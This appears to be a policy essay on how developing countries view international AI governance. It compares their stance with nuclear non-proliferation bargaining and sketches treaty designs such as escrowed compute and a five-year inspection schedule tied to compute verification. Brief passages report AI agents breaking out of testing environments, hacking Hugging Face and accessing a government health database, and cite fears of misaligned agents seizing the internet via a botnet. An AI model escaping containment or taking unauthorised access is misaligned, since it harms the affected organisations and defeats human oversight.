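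AI was a much bigger subject when leaders gathered in New York that September. It came up in 128 of 194 national statements, against five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, quote eleven governments, eight of them from the Global South:

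| Government | Position | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Wants technology transfer, training and affordable access | Asking for benefits |
| DR Congo | Backs a proposed fund for capacity-building and objects to norms that developing countries did not help write | Asking for benefits and objecting to unequal rules |
| South Africa | Wants Africa to help shape the rules and to process more of its own minerals | Asking for benefits and objecting to unequal rules |
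| Barbados | Wants every state to have had a chance to shape the rules | Objecting to unequal rules |
| Pakistan | Warns against letting a few countries or companies control access | Objecting to unequal rules |
| India | Defends each nation's right to develop its own models | Closest to objecting to unequal rules |
| Nigeria | Refuses to let "paranoia" about AI decide its technological future | Neither, since it rejects an approach that puts risk first |
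| Argentina | Opposes regulating AI in advance | Neither, since it opposes such rules regardless of benefits |

None of these eight governments was refusing new obligations until promises were kept. But Jahangir and Hendrix quote only a few sentences from each speech, and some of the other delegations may have gone further.

Argentina and Nigeria didn't ask for anything in return for accepting rules. President Javier Milei objects to any government control of innovation, so a promise of computing power would probably not persuade him to accept a training cap. Nigeria's government might be easier to persuade if an agreement delivered some of the AI benefits for health, education and farming that Vice President Kashim Shettima stressed.

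The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The country's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also mentioned Africa's minerals. These remarks sound the most like bargaining, because industry elsewhere wants the minerals. But in Jahangir and Hendrix's account, neither speaker threatened to withhold them.

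### Responses to calls for a slowdown

Pakistan gave the fullest reply to growing calls, some from AI companies, to slow frontier AI development. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. But he warned that the safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). He wanted every country to take part in the decisions, under the UN.

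A year earlier, Defence Minister Khawaja Asif had warned the Council against a "technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Dar's argument is similar to Brazil's objection to President Bush's enrichment proposal in 2004. Both governments acknowledged the danger but objected to a remedy that would preserve other countries' lead. Extra computing power alone would not satisfy Dar, because he objects to who makes the decisions.

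Other governments have been more willing to support oversight. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched an appeal (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The appeal calls on companies to test frontier models before deploying them, and on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. The signatories say this must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

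The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the appeal at its launch, as did the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China (Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026)). The Emirates' signature may matter most, because an agreement would require access to the large data centres in the Gulf. All these governments supported exploring verification without first demanding chips or money. But they committed to very little, because the appeal leaves open what an institution would verify and which countries would have to admit inspectors.

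South Africa and the Emirates accepted the nuclear protocol without waiting for disarmament, while Brazil, Egypt and India were not among the appeal's first signatories. This is weak evidence, because a government can be missing from a list when its officials are slow or it dislikes a sponsor's wording, and the appeal remained open.

For now, the United States is a more obvious obstacle to an international agreement than any developing country. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A White House official said that Washington would press the Group of 20 (G20) large economies not to create new oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Two days after that report appeared, the G20 agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed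 up innovation and investment (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). Brazil and India, both G20 members, don't need to refuse an inspection system that the United States is already trying to prevent.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants a different result. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for global action to keep AI under human control (Reuters, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Under his proposed "Manchester Compact", governments would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

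Other governments have had little time to respond, and no Global South government appears to have publicly tied its support to benefits. Some could object to the G20 as the forum before they consider the content. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that every state must have had a chance to shape the rules. Barbados and most African countries have no seat of their own in the G20.

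### Brazil, Egypt and India

Brazil's complaints about AI resemble those it has made in nuclear diplomacy. As host of the BRICS summit, President Lula said that AI must not be "a privilege for the few", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The BRICS leaders defended "technological autonomy", which was also a central aim of the defence strategy in which Brazil set its disarmament condition. But their AI statement included no similar condition. Brazil's diplomats know how to draft one, though other members might have kept it out of a text that all of them had to approve.

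Brazil has also joined broad international statements on AI, including one signed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Since then, the American rule of November 2026 has given it a specific grievance by making it harder for Brazilian buyers to obtain advanced chips. If the United States asked Brazil to open its data centres while that rule was in force, Brazil could reasonably ask it to lift the rule first. This linkage would be more practical than Brazil's disarmament condition, because one government could grant the request and Brazil would know when it had done so.

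Egypt agreed to the BRICS statement as a member, but it is not on the list of countries that signed in Paris. According to Brookings, France included Egypt, Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea in 2026 summit discussions that covered AI infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. At a forum in Cairo that September, former prime minister Essam Sharaf warned that AI could make the Global South more dependent on foreign software, data and computing power (Xinhua's *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026)). Sharaf, who no longer speaks for the government, proposed more cooperation, including on global governance, and did not suggest refusing rules.

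Egypt's nuclear record suggests it might set a condition unrelated to benefits. If Israel, which has an advanced technology industry, stayed out of an AI agreement, Egypt might refuse to join until Israel did. Offering Egypt chips would not meet that condition. The BRICS statement is little help in judging whether Egypt would do this, because the leaders left out military AI.

In public, India mostly argues for the freedom to develop its own AI. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar told the General Assembly that each nation had a right to shape its AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models". A year earlier, in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025) told the Security Council on India's behalf that governance should promote innovation and make AI's benefits accessible to all.

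A training cap would therefore set India back more than a country with no plans to train large models. Foreign computing time would do little to make up for this, because Indian companies would still depend on someone else's technology. Jaishankar also said that AI would be part of India's partnerships with the Global South, which suggests India sees itself as a provider of benefits as well as a recipient.

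India held out for a benefit over the ozone treaty and won an exception from the nuclear suppliers. The nuclear case suggests that India might respond to proposed limits on compute by seeking special terms for itself before joining a general refusal, so other developing countries could not count on it to hold out with them.

### Nobody has asked about compute verification

Nobody appears to have formally asked a Global South government to accept compute verification. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal comes closest, ahead of American export rules, which put duties on chip owners rather than on their governments.

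A government has little reason to announce that it will refuse a request nobody has made, since doing so could worry investors and would gain it nothing. So the fact that governments aren't withholding agreement now is weak evidence that they would admit inspectors if asked.

Egypt in 1995 and Brazil in 2004 sounded more open to inspections than they did after they had settled on refusing the Additional Protocol. An official who praises independent AI audits today may likewise be less open to foreign inspectors visiting a data centre in São Paulo.

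Strong complaints are not good evidence that a government will later refuse, either. Indonesia and South Africa supported the Non-Aligned Movement's demands for disarmament but still accepted the protocol. South Africa appears to be doing something similar on AI, since it objects to Africa's small role in making the rules but also signed the appeal for oversight.

The statements do show that governments would probably argue about who had written the agreement, whether the United States and China had accepted the same inspections, and whether their own companies could still develop advanced models. We know much less about how burdensome they would find verification, because that would depend on details no government has yet seen, such as how many sites inspectors could visit and what they could copy. In the earlier bargaining model, a heavy enough burden could by itself determine whether a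 government accepts the agreement.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear comparison predicts governments' arguments better than it predicts their decisions. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping and the BRICS leaders' defence of a right to develop AI closely resemble arguments that governments make at NPT conferences.

In both nuclear weapons and AI, a few countries took an early lead, and others suspect that new rules will preserve it. The NPT wrote that inequality into law by setting a cut-off date for nuclear-weapon status. No AI treaty divides countries this way, but American chip rules already treat them differently, and a training cap that exempted existing models would add to the inequality.

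Some of the promises are also as vague as the NPT's promise to share nuclear technology. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal calls for every region to have access to scientific capacity and expertise, but it doesn't specify how much or by when. If a government received only a few training courses, it and the donor could disagree about whether the promise had been kept.

Many of the same institutions handle both disarmament and AI. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue were their countries' permanent representatives to the UN, who usually deal with disarmament as well. Officials who remember why Brazil, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa voted against Russia's fuel reserve may look for the same danger in an offer of AI access. But governments from the same old bloc can disagree about AI. Argentina stands with Brazil on the Additional Protocol, yet under Milei it is closer to the United States on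 regulating AI.

The main reason to expect a different outcome is that the benefits are easier to deliver than disarmament. A donor could give Brazilian researchers computing time this year and more next year if both sides kept their promises, so a government would not have to wait decades to learn whether an agreement was working. But donors could stop halfway, and a government that had already opened its data centres might feel cheated.

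Companies already sell AI directly to people and businesses in developing countries, and anyone can download some capable models for free. In the Xinhua report, Gustavo Lema of the Latin American Council of Social Sciences says that Latin American countries already use Chinese tools to deal with climate change and improve production. A government that can get AI without a treaty has less reason to wait for one or to accept inspections in return for access.

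But buying a service doesn't give a country the ability to build one, and governments are asking for that ability. At the Global Dialogue, the co-chairs stressed that countries need capacity as well as access, and Wagner rejected the role of mere user. Delegates at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 worried about advanced computing becoming concentrated in rich economies (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

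China's position also makes the bargaining different. It is one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, but on AI it is also a member of BRICS and an alternative supplier. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China initiated. Countries that dislike American conditions may hope for better ones from Beijing, just as Saudi Arabia could look to other reactor suppliers when the United States demanded the protocol. China's shortage of advanced chips limits the computing power it can offer, though sharing models costs it less.

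Many developing countries also want protection from AI. The Stimson Center reports that Security Council members have raised concerns about disinformation and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that Somalia and Sierra Leone said AI's uneven spread leaves vulnerable countries at risk. Frontier AI can already harm governments and companies that aren't developing it. The Center on International Cooperation describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database.

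This gives governments a reason to accept an agreement even if the benefits are late. Non-nuclear states had a similar reason, because they did not want their neighbours to acquire the bomb. But compute verification mainly targets large training runs. It would do little to stop someone using an existing model to spread disinformation, so a government could be very worried about AI and still see no point in inspecting its own data centres.

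The last difference is that no AI treaty exists whose promises the leading countries could have broken. Non-nuclear states can point to Article VI and more than fifty years of history. UN members have kept some of their early commitments on AI, and the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel are now operating. Funding is less certain, and the capacity-building fund that DR Congo supports is still a proposal.

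Even so, governments remember earlier disappointments. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, described the AI divide as a successor to the existing digital divide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared the AI debate with the one on climate change, where rich countries met their best-known promise two years late. Finance ministers who remember that delay may doubt a new pledge from the start.

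UN members will review the Global Digital Compact in 2027. Schoemaker (2026) warns in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that a little-noticed decision about the review's scope could determine how much influence poorer countries have over what follows. If the review covers what countries have received as well as what they have discussed, it could give developing countries their first official record of which promises on AI have not been kept.

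## How could an AI agreement keep obligations and benefits in step?

Most recent proposals for AI agreements make benefits depend on following the rules, but few make a state's obligations depend on whether it has received the benefits, as the ozone treaty did for developing countries.

Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, members would sell large numbers of advanced AI chips only to states that were complying with an international agency's safeguards. New chips outclass old ones so quickly that buyers can't usefully stockpile them, so a cut-off would soon hurt those buyers. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar scheme, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Clare, Manning and Dennis's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* also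 lists access to AI as a way to reward countries that adopt common safety rules. Any of these arrangements would let suppliers punish importers for breaking their promises, but would give importers little way to punish suppliers for doing the same.

### Writing the link into the treaty

Negotiators could state in the treaty that a country's next obligation takes effect only when a named body certifies that the promised benefit has arrived. They would also need to specify who rules on complaints, which the climate convention, unlike the ozone treaty, does not do.

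In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* proposed a single framework, with annexes, to cover both the evaluation of frontier models and fairer access to AI. A single framework makes it easier to link the two, but governments could still finish the annex on risk and neglect the one on access because it costs donors money. They could prevent this by having both annexes enter into force on the same day. This would cause delay, as with the Pandemic Agreement.

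Promised benefits also depend on who can amend the agreement. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the executive council could amend the text by consensus, while other parties could only recommend changes. Since the council would start with just the United States and China, those two governments could delete their own promise of chips. Recipients would be safer if changing a benefit also required a majority of them, as contested votes on the ozone fund do.

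### Paying in instalments

Exchanging benefits and obligations in instalments limits how much either side can lose at once. One government delivers part of the benefit, the other takes one step, and inspectors confirm that step before the next delivery.

A strict version would pay only for results, which could shut out the poorest countries. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026) divides investment in a country's AI into three stages. In the first, governments build basic data centres and research capacity, which attract little commercial money and need grants or long-term, low-risk loans. Payment tied to performance may become practical only in the second stage, when projects have clearer milestones. A customs service that can't afford to set up a chip register can't complete one to earn the payment, so it needs the first instalment before it starts work.

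Cai and Guan, international relations scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai, also recommend phased rules for countries with little capacity. They argue that getting developing countries to sign is easy, but that real inclusion means enabling them to evaluate models, regulate procurement and use computing power. By that standard, some of each instalment should go towards things a country keeps, such as trained inspectors.

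Once a government has received the last instalment, it has no further payment to lose by breaking the agreement, so some benefit has to continue for as long as the inspections do.

### Putting money or compute in escrow

With escrow, the payer gives the money to a neutral trustee, such as a development bank, which releases it when the recipient government completes an agreed step. If the payer had to deposit the money before the recipient signed, the recipient would not depend on a foreign parliament approving the money every year.

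The earlier bargaining model shows why this could work better than a larger promise. When the obligation cost 4 and the benefit had a 20 per cent chance of arriving, the government refused whether the benefit was worth 10 or 100. With a benefit of 10, refusing was worth 0.4, while accepting was worth 10 times the chance of delivery, minus 3 (the cost of 4 less the security gain of 1). The government would therefore accept if the chance of delivery after accepting rose above 34 per cent and the chance after refusing stayed at 20 per cent.

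Money in an account may not be enough, because a few providers control access to AI and can withdraw it. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 from a network of research institutes, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses to reduce this risk. The trustee could also hold computing capacity. Stored chips would lose value as newer ones came out, so reserving time at a working data centre outside the payer's territory would be better. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, placing key AI infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if a party left the agreement.

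Legislatures may dislike setting money aside for years, and both sides will care who appoints the trustee. But if a payer refuses to make even a small deposit, the other government learns before it signs that the payer may not keep its promise.

### Giving powerful states numbers and dates

Article VI of the NPT sets no numerical targets or deadline for disarmament. Recent proposals to slow frontier AI development suggest how an AI agreement could define duties more precisely.

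*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues for starting with these reports because a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors properly.

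*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on making AI more capable from 66 per cent of its compute to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. Their proposal is not about developing countries, but a treaty could turn it into a promise to them. It could, for instance, bar any company in the United States or China from using more than 20 per cent of its compute for such research, starting in January 2029. Brazil or Kenya could then check a published figure.

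A percentage limit alone would leave a loophole. If the company's total compute grew more than 3.3-fold, 20 per cent of the new total would be more than 66 per cent of the old one, and the company could do more of this research than before. So the treaty would also need a limit in chip-hours. Even then, numerical limits would only make a broken promise obvious, without forcing a powerful state to keep it.

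### Inspecting frontier states first

Non-nuclear states have long complained that the countries pressing them to accept inspections accept fewer themselves. An AI agreement could avoid this by first inspecting the states that have the most compute. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance and China about 15 per cent. The American share may not fall soon, since about 75 per cent of the data-centre capacity under construction in September 2025 was in the United States, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide*.

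*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also starts with companies at the frontier. Anthropic, the leading AI company that Dario Amodei heads, has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers the evaluators the key to verifying any other commitment, though the steps need not happen strictly in order.

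Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with declarations and early research on verification. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and their data centres, and other countries could start making voluntary disclosures. Governments would also begin pooling resources at this stage, so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for fully independent programmes. Some benefits would therefore arrive before the binding limits.

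An agreement that starts with frontier AI might never extend beyond it. While inspectors concentrated on the United States and China, developers could also move work to a country that had no inspections yet. If a company admits evaluators voluntarily, Egypt and Brazil still have no right to see the findings.

### Recognising regional inspectors

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns that developing countries may get a verification system that they "can use but cannot govern". To avoid this, Gomes proposes regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia or Mercosur in South America. The authorities would verify compliance, handle disputes and adapt standards to local rules. Smaller countries could pool their experts in consortia modelled on the regional registries that distribute internet addresses.

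A government that would refuse American inspectors might accept regional ones. But the experience with ABACC suggests settling in advance what regional inspectors must be able to find. If they only counted declared chips, they would leave the same gap as ABACC does, and other countries would still want someone to look for hidden data centres. The agreement could give regional bodies the power to search for these and let international inspectors join a random sample of their visits. Joint visits would discourage neighbours from going easy on one another, a particular risk where one country owns most of the region's chips.

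### Setting duties by computing capacity

Most countries have few AI chips to inspect. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips used for AI. Even Brazil has about 1 per cent of the world's data centres and 0.2 per cent of its computing power, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*.

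A treaty could therefore require only a short yearly declaration from a country with fewer than, say, 1,000 advanced chips in total. Inspections would start above that level, and inspectors would also check workloads at sites with more than 10,000 chips. Unlike the NPT's cut-off date, these thresholds would base each country's duties on what it has now, and the heaviest duties would fall on the richest countries.

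The draft by Scher and colleagues would burden small owners more than large ones. Clusters above its 16-chip limit but below 1,000 chips would have to move into a manageable number of secure sites, while large data centres could stay where they were if their owners could secure them. A university might therefore have to send its chips elsewhere while a cloud company kept its own building.

Thresholds cause problems when a country outgrows them. Saudi Arabia became a holdout as its nuclear plans expanded, just as inspections began to matter. An AI agreement should make the heavier duties automatic when a country crosses a threshold, because by then its government will have more to protect and more reason to refuse them.

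### A five-year schedule

Suppose a country has 20,000 H100-class chips in four data centres, and a richer government wants it to accept compute verification. The figures below are invented and based on a price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Year | The payer delivers | Value | The host then accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A grant for a chip register and staff | $10 million | Reporting the owner and location of its AI chips |
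| 2 | 5 million chip-hours | $10 million | Scheduled inspections of declared data centres |
| 3 | 10 million chip-hours | $20 million | Inspections at 24 hours' notice |
| 4 | Monitoring equipment and training | $20 million | Workload checks at one data centre |
| 5 | 10 million chip-hours | $20 million | Workload checks at all four |

The payer delivers computing time in four equal parts each year, and the host's new duty begins after the first part arrives. The payer also keeps $20 million in escrow, enough to replace any one year's delivery. After year five, it continues to supply 10 million chip-hours a year, the output of about 1,140 H100s, for as long as the host accepts the checks. A committee with equal numbers from each side certifies the deliveries and the steps.

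Reporting comes first because it is cheap and helps inspectors decide where to go. Specialists disagree about what should follow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts remote monitoring before visits to data centres, because on-site inspections are politically contentious. The schedule puts visits next, as Scher and Thiergart would, but a host that disliked them could replace some with automatic checks once those worked.

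### If the payer defaults in year three

In January of year three the payer delivers 2.5 million chip-hours, and the host starts admitting inspectors at short notice. The payer then gets a new government, which stops the programme. The payer still owes 7.5 million chip-hours, worth $15 million.

Without escrow, the host has received $25 million of the $40 million due by the end of that year. It can stop the short-notice visits, but it can't take back what the inspectors have already learned about its data centres.

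With escrow, the payer gets 60 days to resume payment. If it doesn't, the trustee spends $15 million from the account on computing time from another provider, and the short-notice visits continue until the end of the year. If nobody refills the account by then, year four doesn't start. The host goes back one step, to the scheduled inspections it accepted in year two, and continues to report its chips. Another donor could restart the agreement from there.

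The escrow could still fall short. If the price of computing time rose to $3 per chip-hour, the missing hours would cost $22.5 million, and the $20 million in escrow would buy only about 6.7 million of them. A payer that controlled chip exports could also block other providers. To prevent this, the host would need a clause committing the payer to license any replacement.

### If the host defaults in year three

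Suppose the payer keeps its word, but in June the host turns inspectors away from one data centre. By then the host has received money and computing time worth $30 million, most of which the payer can't recover. The payer can withhold the two remaining deliveries, worth $10 million.

Sixty days is too long to give the host to put things right, because at the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of the size the draft treaty bans in under three days. Scher and colleagues propose that a government acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, which is still too slow. Deliveries should stop as soon as the host refuses entry and resume once inspectors get in. The host may object that the payer gets more time, but a training run can't be undone, unlike a late delivery, which the payer can make up.

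If the host says it is protecting trade secrets, the committee could quickly arrange something like the managed access used in nuclear inspections. If the host still refuses, the response could escalate in the steps that Gomes suggests. First the host would have to correct the problem under closer monitoring, then it would lose its certification, and finally it would face a multilateral body whose members could stop supplying it with chips. Cutting off the supply would work slowly, because the 20,000 chips already in the country would keep running.

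Chips with a remote off switch would give the payer a faster remedy, but few governments would want a foreign power to control the switch. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shut-off. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a host that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters during that time. This would discourage withdrawal, but it could also discourage a cautious government from joining.

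### Objections to conditional obligations

Making obligations conditional on each other lets any party stall. A host that wants to delay inspections can dispute the quality of every delivery, and a payer short of money can find fault with every report. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states would respond to non-compliance through other channels, probably including ceasing to verify and comply themselves. That might deter cheating between great powers, but it would be a disproportionate response to a late grant. Negotiators can limit the disruption by letting a missed obligation suspend only the step that depends on it. They can also treat a delivery or step as certified if the committee hasn't voted within 30 days, though a determined government could still cause a month's delay each time.

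The need for safety may also be too urgent to wait for development finance. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That fear was not a measured forecast, but if it is borne out, a schedule that reaches full workload checks in year five would be too slow. The best answer is to make the lightest and most urgent duties unconditional. Every member could report its chips and ban the most dangerous training from the first day, while the more demanding inspections followed the schedule. Poorer states would still be accepting some duties before they are paid, which is what they object to, so the frontier states would have to accept the same duties on the same day.

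A third difficulty is that sharing development resources such as compute could help spread the dangerous capabilities that the agreement is meant to limit, as Clare and colleagues warn. In the example, the 10 million chip-hours delivered in year three would be enough for 14 forbidden training runs of about 694,000 chip-hours each. The payer would therefore have to supply the hours from a data centre where it could check how the host used them. It could instead offer finished AI services, such as tools for cyber defence, which carry less risk. But these would not satisfy a government that wants to build its own models, and they would make it more dependent on the payer.

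In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) try to address both concerns by combining technology transfer and a share of the economic gains with limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities. A recipient could still take the benefits and refuse the next step. In the example, a host could collect $20 million in the first two years, then decide that short-notice visits were too intrusive. The payer would at least have received a chip register and a year of inspections for its money. To persuade the host to continue, each new delivery has to be worth more to it than what it gives up by taking the next step. That becomes harder as AI gets cheaper, because a host that can buy the same computing time on the open market loses little by giving up the payer's.
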